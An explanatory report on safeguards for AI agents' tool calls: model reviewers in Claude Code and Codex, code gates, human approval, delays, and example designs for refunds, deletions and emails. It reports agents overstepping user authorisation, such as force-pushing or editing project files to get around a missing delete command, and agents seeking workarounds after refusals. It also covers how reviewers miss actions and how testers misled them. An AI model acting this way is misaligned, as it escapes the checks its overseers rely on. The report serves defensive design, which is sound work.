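A second model can take over many routine approvals, but it can't replace a hard code gate, or a careful person where the stakes are high. In Anthropic's early tests, the model reviewer in Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls and missed 17% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In an independent test built around vague requests, it missed most of the unauthorised actions.

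### Why developers replace approval prompts

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that users of OpenAI's programming agent Codex avoid approval prompts as Claude Code users do, by switching them off or writing very broad rules. Prompts also hold up an agent that could otherwise work for hours. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have needed a person's approval, but with a model reviewer the agent stopped to ask a person three times.

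Anthropic's version is auto mode, which *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced as a research preview on the company's Team plan. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* dates the announcement to March 2026. Auto mode became the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*, and recent versions of Claude Code start terminal sessions in it on any plan. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those three plans the next week. The safety figures in that announcement cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well the reviewer works elsewhere.

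### How auto mode decides

Anthropic describes a series of checks, most of which avoid calling the reviewer at all:

1. A call runs at once if it can't change anything, such as a file search, or if it matches a narrow rule that the user has set.
2. An edit to a file inside the project also runs at once, because the user can restore the earlier version.
3. Every other call goes to a fast filter. A model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block when in doubt.
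4. If the filter flags the call, the model looks at it again, reasons step by step and makes the final decision.

Auto mode suspends the user's very broad rules, such as one that allows any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the filter.

The model's prompt contains more than twenty rules on what to block, a few exceptions, and instructions for deciding what the user has authorised. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorised until the user agrees to it. The model must also judge a command by its effect, not its appearance. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model evaluates the script's contents, which a person shown only `python3 setup.py` in an approval request can't see.

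When the model blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program asks a person, or ends the run if the agent is running unattended.

### Why the reviewer doesn't read the agent's explanations

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes all of the agent's explanations because a mistaken one, such as a false claim that the agent owns a file, could mislead the reviewer. It also removes the results of tool calls, such as web pages and file contents, because prompt injections enter through them.

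When Anthropic put the explanations and results back, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages along with the explanations and results led to the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the reviewer can't tell where a value came from. Suppose the shop used the same design for refunds. The reviewer would receive the customer's complaint about a lamp and a call to refund order A-20790, but not the order lookup showing that A-20790 was a kettle. Like a supervisor who sees only the call's four arguments, it couldn't tell that the refund was for the wrong item. The shop's program could solve this by adding the item's name from its own records. Anthropic has since made a similar change so that, for example, the reviewer receives the project's current status before a command that could discard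 unsaved work.

A shop also can't treat consent the way auto mode does. A Claude Code user is usually entitled to authorise changes to her own project, but a customer can't authorise her own refund. The shop's reviewer should use the customer's message to work out what she wants and the shop's policy to decide whether she may have it.

### The 0.4% and the 17%

Anthropic published error rates for the fast filter alone and for the whole process.

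| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes about 810 of the filter's 850 false blocks but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. If 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls were harmful, the two steps together would, at these rates, block about 40 legitimate calls and eight harmful ones.

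The 17% is a rough figure because it comes from only 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer may miss a larger share of those.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. One user had told the agent to "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history, and the reviewer treated the request as permission. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

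People rarely spell out how far their permission extends, so the reviewer has to infer it. If it interprets requests narrowly, it blocks actions the user wanted. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but found no version that did more good than harm.

A low false-block rate per call can still affect many sessions. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful. But a false-block rate of 0.4% per call would produce the same 10% if each session had 26 reviewed calls, even if none of the calls were harmful.

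### Vague requests and unreviewed edits

The reviewer did much worse in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, where Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on requests that were easy to over-interpret. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs. Each environment also contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone, such as a colleague's jobs. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something.

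| Actions | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to the reviewer (160) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits, not reviewed (93) | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All (253) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

Ji and colleagues stress that these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests at the edge of what the user had authorised. The test also dates from April, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more information. Another Claude model labelled the actions, though a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

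The file edits reveal a gap in the design, because auto mode allows edits inside the project without review. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it directly edited the list of files, which was inside the project. The benchmark probably exaggerates the problem, since it represents whole systems as files in the project folder, and editing such a file would often change nothing in a real system. But if a project file does control a live system, the assumption that edits are harmless is wrong.

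Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%. Most of the improvement came from tasks about restarting services, where the reviewer stopped some unauthorised restarts in production.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI combines its model reviewer with a sandbox that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. Anything the sandbox permits runs without review, and in the snapshot this was 9,280 of the 10,000 actions. When the agent asks to do something outside the sandbox, a separate Codex agent approves or denies the request.

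According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer usually receives tool results and the messages the agent showed the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything. It could find out that order A-20790 was for a kettle, but it also reads text that an attacker or a mistaken agent may have written. The two companies tested their reviewers on different actions, so their error rates don't show which design is better.

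The Codex reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely interrupts people, but it doesn't quite measure correctness, because users approve harmful actions too. In synthetic cases, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories, including the theft of secrets. The latter rate fell to 90.2% when the test added deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional actions it missed too minor to block.

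They also report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer offers no guarantee. An agent that hid its aims could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

### Tests by outside firms

Anthropic also had two outside firms test auto mode against attacks. Apollo Research worked with the company for two weeks and supplied synthetic attacks. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, and the reviewer's miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the stronger reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic cautions that 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

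Anthropic commissioned the other test from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each.

| Agent | Successful attacks without a reviewer | Successful attacks with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, three recent models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero is weak evidence about the reviewer, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it. The fall from 19.03% to 5.83% for OpenAI's product is better evidence that a reviewer can help. The comparison between the companies has other weaknesses. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, it replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the result. Repeating 72 scenarios also provides less evidence than running 720 different attacks would.

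### A model reviewer or a code gate?

Part of the approver's job is applying written rules, which a gate can also do. *NOMOS*, the paper on compiling policies into gates, uses the airline tasks to compare gates with a model reviewer that read the whole conversation before every change to the database.

| Safeguard | Runs completed | Tasks completed in all five attempts | Model calls in 250 runs |
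|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled gate | 47.6% | 32.0% | 0 |
| Model reviewer | 47.2% | 38.0% | 347 |

Neither difference in success is statistically significant, but with only 50 tasks, the test could easily miss a moderate advantage for either side. With a local model as the reviewer, the share of tasks completed in all five attempts fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's 32.0%. A company that can't send customer conversations to an outside provider may therefore get a much worse reviewer, but its gate would work just as well.

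The same people built the gate and the reviewer it was tested against, and these figures count completed tasks, not forbidden calls. Still, the figures give a shop no reason to pay for a model to check whether a refund exceeds the order price.

### Code for the records, a model for the conversation

*Think Before You Act* (October 2026) describes a "decision gate" that divides the checks between code and a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the written policy into ordinary code and a list of yes/no questions. The code checks whatever the records can establish, such as dates and amounts. The decision model answers questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked to cancel the booking. The program treats an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

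With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the airline results were:

| Safeguard | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without any check | 50.0% |

Code accounts for most of the gain. Adding the questions solved only two more tasks out of 50, in a test that ran once. With the full system, four of the six agents tested on the airline tasks completed more tasks in all three attempts, and two completed fewer. One agent improved just as much when every change was sent back without being checked, so it may just have benefited from another try.

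In a separate replay of 260 proposed changes, the decision model caught 32 of the 101 wrong ones and raised two false alarms among the 159 correct ones. Even if it had answered every question correctly, it would have missed 42 of the wrong changes, because none of the questions covered their errors. The questions came from the airline's policy, and a change can follow the policy without being what the customer asked for. For the kettle refund, the shop would have to add a question such as "Is this the item the customer complained about?"

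The decision gate doesn't always stop a forbidden call. The agent gets two chances to revise a flagged change, and the program then runs the agent's next proposal without checking it. This lets a benchmark continue, but a shop should refuse the refund or send it to a person.

### Which decisions suit a model reviewer?

A model reviewer is most useful for checking an agent's next action against the user's request when no one can write that check as a rule in advance. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. The reviewer detected the mismatch. A gate could have blocked that role, but only if someone had anticipated it.

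A second model also suits decisions that come up too often for people to keep reviewing carefully, provided the operator can tolerate some misses. A shop could use one to check that the reason for each small refund matches the customer's complaint. The hard code gate should still run, and the model should be unable to overrule it, so that a misreading of the conversation can't lift the refund limit.

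The case for a human approver is stronger when a single miss would do serious harm. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though its reviewer model blocked 89% of the planted commands and the testers blocked only 13.6%.

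## How much delay does each safeguard add?

Schema validation and code gates usually add well under a second to a call. Human approval adds about 16 to 39 seconds when the person is watching the screen, judging by one study, and can add hours when they aren't.

A safeguard can add up to three kinds of delay. Computing time is how long software takes to run a check. Decision time is how long a person takes to read a request and answer it. Waiting time is how long the request sits before someone starts reading it. Schemas, gates and model reviewers add computing time, while human approval adds mostly decision time and waiting time.

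### Measured times

| Safeguard | Measured time | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema enforced during decoding | 1.69 s per call, against 1.63 s without (+0.06 s) | Qwen2.5-1.5B, 200 calendar calls each way | Ray |
| Schema enforced during decoding | 5% to 21% fewer tokens per second | Two models of 8 billion parameters, 8 or 32 requests at once | Verma |
| Hard code gate | About 3 microseconds per decision | 1,801 recorded calls, replayed without an agent | *NOMOS* |
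| Model reviewer | 37.1 s per run, against 21.3 s with a gate (+74%) | 250 simulated airline conversations | *NOMOS* |
| Human approval | Median of 16.3 to 38.6 s per decision | 80 volunteers, four versions of the prompt | Hossain and colleagues |

Constrained decoding used to be slower because older software paused the model at every token to work out which tokens were allowed, so Verma expected it to at least halve the number of tokens per second. Newer software probably works this out while the model is computing, though Verma measured only the overall speed. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) reports a similar loss of speed, 10% to 15%, with XGrammar, a constrained-decoding program, on a much smaller model handling 32 requests at once.

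A complicated grammar can still cause a long delay. In *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026), a newer version of XGrammar made a model take seven to nine times as long to write code in the programming language Bython. The refund schema has only four fields, so its delay should be much closer to the figures in the table. New schemas can also add a delay because XGrammar has to compile each grammar before using it, according to *XGrammar-2* (2026). The shop can compile the grammar for `issue_refund` once, but an agent that loads unfamiliar tools during a task has to wait while their grammars compile.

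The 3 microseconds for a gate cover only evaluating the rules. The shop's refund gate also has to read the order from a database and may have to wait for a lock. These steps probably take milliseconds, about a thousand times longer, but no customer would notice the delay.

The airline runs took 21.3 seconds with the gate and 20.1 seconds with no safeguard. The gate's check takes only a few microseconds, so it can't explain the extra 1.2 seconds. The agent may have spent some of that time retrying after a refusal, and some of the difference may be chance.

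The model reviewer made 347 decisions in the 250 runs, so the extra 15.8 seconds per run come to about 11 seconds per decision. But it refused half of the calls it checked, so this figure also includes time the agent spent trying alternatives. The delay was greatest in the slowest runs, and the 95th-percentile run took 2.8 times as long with the reviewer as with the gate.

The volunteers in the human study were already sitting at the screen, so their times include no waiting. The more detailed prompts were also more tiring. On a standard workload questionnaire, volunteers scored the plain prompt 27 and the two most detailed prompts 43 and 44.

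### How long do requests wait?

Nobody seems to have published how long people take to answer approval requests in production, so a company that wants to know will have to measure it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording approval times as part of the evidence that human approval is a real control and not a formality.

It would help to record both when a person opens a request and when she answers it. If a supervisor opens a refund request after three hours and approves it two seconds later, the shop has too few people watching the queue, and the supervisor probably didn't read the request. The total time of three hours would reveal only the staffing problem.

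Many companies can accept some delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed agents in detail and found that only 5 had to respond in real time. Another 7 involved human review with relaxed timing, 5 ran in the background, and 3 combined these patterns. Interviewees said an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. Voice agents are the main exception, because callers expect answers at conversational speed.

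A customer who asks for a refund by chat is somewhere in between. She will expect a reply within seconds, but the agent can reply that a supervisor has to approve the refund and that the shop will email her the result.

### A task with 200 calls

Suppose an agent makes 200 calls to complete a task, and 20 of them need a person's approval. Each call takes six seconds, including the time the model needs to write it, so the task would take 20 minutes without any approvals. The person needs 20 seconds to decide on each request. The added delay is then:

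delay = (number of waits × waiting time) + (number of requests × decision time)

If the person approving the agent's actions is at the screen, 20 decisions of 20 seconds each add 6 minutes and 40 seconds. If she is doing other work and takes 15 minutes on average to notice a request, an agent that stops at each one waits another five hours in total. If the agent can submit all 20 requests together, it waits for her to notice only once.

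| Person | Waiting | Deciding | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the screen | None | 7 min | 27 min |
| Away, one request at a time | 5 h | 7 min | 5 h 27 min |
| Away, one batch of 20 | 15 min | 7 min | 42 min |

At the rate in Ray's test, schema decoding would add a total of 12 seconds to the 200 calls. Having a model instead of a person review the 20 calls would add just under four minutes, at 11 seconds each.

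In the 27-minute version, the person spends only seven minutes deciding, but a new request interrupts her about every 80 seconds, so she can't do much else. The batch takes 15 minutes longer, but she is free except for the seven minutes she spends deciding.

Batches work well for 20 unrelated refunds, but not when the agent needs the result of one approved call before it can write the next. If the 20 calls fall into four groups that have to run in order, the task has four waits and takes 1 hour and 27 minutes. Batches also make it tempting to add an "approve all" button, which would save most of the seven minutes of review by letting the reviewer skip it.

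The agent can also work while it waits for approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which a call that needs approval immediately returns a reference number and an estimated wait. The agent can then do other work or tell the user about the delay, and the software notifies the agent when someone has decided. If most of the other 180 calls don't depend on the approvals, the agent could make those calls during the 15-minute wait.

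### Saving the task and starting it again

Like OpenAI's toolkit, other current agent frameworks save the agent's state at the pause, so a restart during a long wait doesn't lose the task. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, the company's agent framework, LangGraph, then waits indefinitely for an answer. In AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, the run instead ends at the pause and the answer starts a new one, according to its *Interrupts* documentation.

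Resuming can repeat work. In LangGraph, a developer divides the agent's program into steps called nodes. After an approval, the program restarts the node from its first line, not from the line where it paused. Consider this node:

```text
def refund_step(refund):
    email_customer("A supervisor is reviewing your refund")
    answer = interrupt(refund)        # pause for approval
    if answer == "approve":
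        issue_refund(refund)
```

The program emails the customer and pauses. When the supervisor answers, the program starts again at the top and emails the customer a second time before it receives the answer. A duplicate email is only annoying, but a payment at the same point would also go out twice. The developer can prevent this by moving such actions to an earlier node or making them safe to repeat, for example by giving each one a fixed ID.

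A crash just after the approval is harder to handle. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) sets out rules for the software that runs agents, based on building one such program and testing ten others by hand. The program should log every call with side effects before running it, just as the shop records a refund as pending before paying it. If the program later finds a logged call with no result, it should tell the agent that the outcome is unknown and that the agent must check before repeating the call.

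Each request in a batch needs its own ID so that the supervisor can refuse one refund out of 20 and approve the rest. LangChain's documentation shows how to answer several pending requests at once this way.

### When a request should expire

Joshi examined how long five programs wait for a person's answer, and four of them wait indefinitely. Joshi prefers waiting to an automatic refusal, which would answer on the person's behalf, and suggests sending one reminder. That is reasonable for a program on someone's own computer, since they will eventually come back to it. In a shop's queue, an old request can be dangerous because a supervisor may approve it on Thursday based on facts from Monday.

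The shop can let requests expire, but the program should then tell the agent that nobody answered, rather than report a refusal. The agent can submit a new request with current information if the customer still wants the refund. The expiry time should depend on how quickly the facts change. For example, a request to buy stock at a price that the supplier guarantees for 30 minutes shouldn't stay open for a day.

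When an agent is known to be running unattended, such as overnight, Joshi recommends that the program immediately refuse every call that needs approval. Those calls don't go through, but the agent can continue with the rest of the task instead of waiting until morning for approval of the first one.

### Checking the facts again

Running the gate again just before an approved call stops a second refund for the same lamp, and it matters even more with batches. Suppose the agent submits ten refunds of $250 in the morning, before the shop has paid any that day. Each is below the shop's daily cap of $2,000, so the gate sends all ten to the supervisor, who approves them, although they total $2,500. If the program runs the gate again before each payment, it pays the first eight and refuses the last two.

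Prices need a different rule because they may often change by small amounts. Suppose the supervisor approves an order for replacement lamps at $30 each, and the price rises to $31 before the program places it. Asking her again would delay the order over a difference she probably doesn't care about. She could instead approve a maximum, such as $32 per lamp, and the program would ask again only if the price went above that.

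### Refusals, retries and prompts switched off

Every refusal also adds delay, because the agent has to work out what to do next. According to Anthropic, when the model reviewer in Claude Code wrongly blocks an action, the agent typically needs a single retry and then usually finds another way. A wrong refusal by a person who has been away adds far more delay. If she misreads a correct refund and refuses it after 15 minutes, the new request may wait another 15 minutes.

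The wording of the refusal may affect how often the agent retries. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" encourages the agent to retry or look for a workaround. The message should state that the action didn't happen, and whether a person refused it, a rule blocked it or no one was available to ask. Joshi has not established how much this helps, or whether models will still try the same action in a slightly different form.

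The largest indirect harm may come from users who switch the prompts off, as many Claude Code users have. Someone who loses five hours to 20 requests has a good reason to do so, but she then loses the protection too. The shop can make this less tempting by having the gate handle routine cases. If only 5 of the 20 calls still needed a person's approval, the delay with one request at a time would fall from about five hours to 1 hour and 17 minutes.

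### Do people get more done without prompts?

Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed sets of code changes). It has not published the method behind this figure, and the difference may partly reflect which users chose auto mode.

For example, suppose heavy users of Claude Code produce ten pull requests a month and light users produce five, whichever mode they use. If half of the auto-mode users are heavy users but only a fifth of the other users are, the two groups average 7.5 and 6 pull requests a month. The auto-mode users then produce 25% more, even though the mode has no effect. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of output, since a developer can split the same work into more of them.

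In Anthropic's article *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. The gain in output is smaller and depends on how long each interruption lasts. For example, an agent might go from working two minutes between interruptions to working 18. If a person at the screen answers each one in 20 seconds, the agent gets about 15% more done per hour. If each interruption lasts 15 minutes because nobody is watching, it gets more than four and a half times as much done.

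A software engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m., it worked until 5 a.m., and it had three pull requests ready in the morning. With ordinary approval prompts, it would have stopped at the first one while he slept. He still reviews the agent's work when it comments on a colleague's code. An engineer at Gusto, another customer, checks every call by hand when the agent works on production systems, and accepts the delay because a mistake there could be catastrophic.

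## Which safeguards should a payment, a database change and an outgoing message have?

A refund needs tight limits in code, and a person's approval only when something about it looks wrong. A deletion in a production database needs a person's approval every time, plus a period in which the shop can undo it. An email to an outside party needs a restricted choice of recipients, a short delay before it is sent, and a person's approval when it has an attachment or goes to someone new.

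### When is a prompt worth its cost?

An approval prompt is worth showing when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that a call is harmful even though it passed the schema and the gate. *L* is the loss if a harmful call goes through, minus whatever the company can recover, and *r* is the share of harmful calls that the reviewer catches. The cost of one prompt, *c*, covers the reviewer's time, the delay, and the correct calls she refuses.

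If a call has a 0.5% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the expected loss is $25. If the reviewer catches 13.6% of harmful calls, as Anthropic's testers did, the approval prompt prevents $3.40 of that loss on average. If the reviewer catches 75.8%, as volunteers did with the most helpful prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, it prevents $18.95. These rates come from very different experiments, so they only illustrate the range and don't show that a better prompt would raise a reviewer's catch rate from 13.6% to 75.8%.

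The cost of an approval prompt also has to be estimated from assumptions. At $40 an hour, 33 seconds of a supervisor's time costs $0.37. If she refuses 14% of correct calls, as those volunteers did, and each wrong refusal costs $10 to sort out, that adds about $1.40. If the delay costs another $1, the total is roughly $2.80 per prompt. The table shows how likely harm must be for a prompt to be worth that cost.

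| Loss if the call goes through | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 75.8% |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | 46% | 8.2% |
| $500 | 4.1% | 0.74% |
| $5,000 | 0.41% | 0.07% |

The shop therefore has no reason to ask for human approval of an ordinary $45 lamp refund. Even a $500 refund needs approval only if refunds of that kind go wrong unusually often.

The rule works best for frequent actions, because the shop can estimate *p* from its own records. For something that has never happened, *p* is a guess. The rule also uses averages, and a shop that could absorb a hundred losses of $500 might not survive a single loss of $50,000. And it treats each prompt separately, although a long run of prompts may lower *r* for all of them. A prompt whose expected savings barely exceed its cost is therefore probably better left out.

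### How misses combine

If safeguards make their errors independently, their miss rates multiply. Suppose the schema misses 50% of harmful payments, the gate 20% and the reviewer 40%. Together they would miss 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 4%.

In practice the errors often overlap. Suppose the shop's agent also pays suppliers, and a fraudster sends an invoice in the lamp supplier's name with his own account number on it. The number has the right format, so the schema accepts it. The agent has already copied it into the supplier's record, so the gate finds a match. The supervisor compares the payment with the same forged invoice that the other two checks relied on, and the numbers match.

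If 10% of harmful payments are like this and the three overall miss rates stay the same, the safeguards together miss about 11.5%, nearly three times the 4% found by multiplying those rates. Improving the reviewer's attention to the other payments could not bring the figure below 10%.

The actual overlap in errors can be much smaller. In Anthropic's test with 1,053 planted commands, the testers and the model reviewer both missed 110, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent. But those commands were plainly dangerous, unlike a forgery designed to look normal.

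The remedy is to give each safeguard a different source of facts. The gate should take account numbers only from a record that the agent can't edit. When a supplier's account number changes, an employee should confirm it by calling the phone number already on file. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a guide for developers, applies the same principle to deciding which of the agent's actions need approval. An attacker's text could mislead a language model that reads it into rating the attacker's request as low-risk. AWS therefore recommends that fixed rules decide, with a model's rating as an optional addition that the rules check again.

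### Who thinks people should review what?

AWS's baseline sorts agent actions into tiers. Agents can read data without approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need a stricter check, such as several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. AWS argues that people start rubber-stamping when they have to review every action, but that an agent has no limits without any review.

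Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has less faith in reviewers. In an interview with The Register (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*), he said he expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and soon a poor one. He would use human approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it", and never at high speed. Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d’humains pour surveiller certaines IA* makes clear that he doesn't want to abolish human supervision.

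Amazon relies mostly on code instead of human oversight. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and narrower rules apply to each task. Whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for what it does. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, says in Hindustan Times' *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a 'kill switch'* that an agent should have at most the permissions of the person operating it, and often far fewer.

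Brandwine argues from experience and a comparison with hospital alarms, without giving figures for agents. His claim about declining attention fits the planted-command test. But The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon added a human check after a series of outages that an internal briefing linked partly to AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer must now sign off on such changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Reviewing a code change is slower and rarer than approving an agent's individual actions, so this requirement is compatible with Brandwine's claim.

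Six cyber agencies from five countries give the most cautious advice. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. TechInformed reports that they also want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records.

These positions differ more on how to pick the cases for human approval than on whether to have a human approver. A $45 refund would go to a person under the agencies' criterion because it is difficult to reverse, and under AWS's baseline because it is a payment. Under the expected-loss rule, the review would not be worthwhile. Even with the better reviewer and a 0.5% chance of harm, the shop would spend $2.80 to save an expected 17 cents, and would tire out the person it needs for larger cases.

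The agencies' criterion makes more sense for rare actions with very large losses, because nobody can estimate *p* well enough to justify skipping human approval. The designs below therefore use expected loss for refunds and require a person to approve every production deletion. The limits are examples, and a shop would set its own.

| | Refund | Deletion in the production database | Email to an outside party |
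|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | Order number; whole cents up to $500; one of three currencies; a reason | Table from a fixed list; 1 to 100 row numbers; a reason | One contact number; up to 2,000 characters; attachments by file number |
| Gate | Customer's own order; total within the price paid; one refund per complaint; daily cap | No unpaid or undelivered orders; backup tested this week; no deletion of logs or backups | Contact approved by an employee; no files drawn from customer records; 20 messages a day |
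| Ask a person | When a check finds a warning sign | Always | For an attachment, a new contact, or a task that involved customer data |
| Person sees | Item, amount, customer's words, earlier refunds, warning sign | Rows affected, original instruction, recent activity, deadline for undoing it | Full message and address, original instruction, source of each file |
| Delay or undo | Payment waits until 6 p.m. | Rows stay recoverable for seven days | Message waits 15 minutes |

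### The refund

The most useful feature of the refund schema may be that it has no field for the destination account. The program always pays the card that the customer used for the order. If an attacker uses prompt injection to try to redirect the refund to another account, the agent has nowhere to enter the account number.

To catch mistakes like the $60 kettle refund, the shop could have a model compare the item's name with the customer's complaint and prompt the supervisor when they don't match. If a third of the flagged refunds are wrong, a prompt about a $60 refund saves an average of $15.16 with the better reviewer and $2.72 with the worse one. Each prompt costs $2.80, so the shop has to measure its own catch rate to know whether prompting saves money. Telling the supervisor what triggered the prompt ("Customer mentions a lamp; this order is for a kettle") should help her catch the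 error.

Other warning signs can come straight from the records, such as a customer's third refund in 90 days. An employee should check now and then how many of the refunds flagged by each warning were wrong, and drop the warnings that are nearly always false.

Refunds to a card usually take days to arrive, so customers will hardly notice if the program holds the payments until 6 p.m. Until then, the shop can still cancel a refund. The hold also lets an employee see the day's refunds together. Twelve refunds for the same lamp could mean a faulty batch or a fraud that nobody would spot from a single refund. The hold prevents losses only if someone checks the list before 6 p.m.

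The program must run the gate again at 6 p.m. rather than rely on the morning's result. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario where an attacker compromises a scheduling component that a support agent uses. The agent keeps using the permissions it received at start-up, and the attacker eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

### The deletion

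A general-purpose database tool accepts commands as text, and a deletion command with a missing condition can empty a table. The tool here accepts only a list of row numbers. A single call can delete at most 100 rows, and the program can show the approver exactly which ones.

Suppose an employee asks the agent to clear out old customer accounts, and the agent picks 64 of them. The supervisor would see:

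```text
DELETE 64 customer accounts from the LIVE database
Employee's words:  "Delete accounts nobody has used for five years."
Last login:        More than 5 years ago for all 64
Last order:        This year for 9 of the 64
Undo:              Possible for 7 days
```

The agent judged use by logins, but nine of these customers order by phone. The gate lets the action through because their orders are paid and delivered. The fourth line gives the supervisor a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

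If she approves anyway, the program marks the rows as deleted and hides them from the shop's other software, then erases them after seven days. The agent has no tool that erases them sooner. This delay may protect the shop better than the approval does. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a deletion is harmful, a permanent loss costs $200,000, restoring the rows costs $500, and someone notices 90% of harmful deletions within the week.

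| Safeguard | Expected loss per deletion |
|---|---|
| None | $1,000 |
| Approval, catching 13.6% | $864 |
| Approval, catching 75.8% | $242 |
| Seven-day undo | $102 |
| Undo, and approval catching 75.8% | $25 |

The 90% is an important assumption. Everyone notices when the whole database disappears, but the deletion of nine phone customers might go unnoticed until they call, which could take months, so the design keeps the approval as well. For deletions that customers have a legal right to demand, the seven days also count towards the shop's deadline.

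These safeguards protect only one route to the data. As the PocketOS deletion showed, the shop must also keep any other production credentials out of the agent's reach. Logs need separate protection because they show what the agent did. TechInformed reports that the six agencies would quarantine any request to delete logs until a person approves it. In this design, the agent's tool refuses such requests outright, and an employee would have to delete the logs another way.

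A refusal should include the reason. Brandwine describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and become fixated on deleting and recreating it. When told that it lacks permission, such an agent looks for another way to delete the data. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt the live system has worked much better, he told The Register, though he gave no figures.

### The email

An agent is about to email the lamp's manufacturer that many lamps arrive broken. The losses such an email might cause are hard to estimate. It could leak customers' addresses or promise something the shop doesn't want to deliver, and the shop can't reliably recall it once it has arrived.

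The agent chooses the recipient by number from a contact list and can't type an address, so an injected instruction to write to a stranger fails. The tool also has no BCC field. An employee has to add each new contact, and for the first month the program asks a person to approve every message to that contact.

For attachments, the program records which data went into each file, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor does, and the gate blocks any file that draws on customer records. This also blocks files that contain only harmless totals, but an employee can check and send these herself.

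The gate checks the recipients and files but not the meaning of the text, so it could let through an email that says "We will pay for the return of every lamp". For routine messages, the shop can replace free text with a template in which the program fills in the order number and the amount. For all other messages, the person who gave the agent the task gets a copy at once and has 15 minutes to cancel the email. This is weaker than an approval because the email goes out if the person does nothing, so it suits messages where a mistake would be embarrassing rather than costly.

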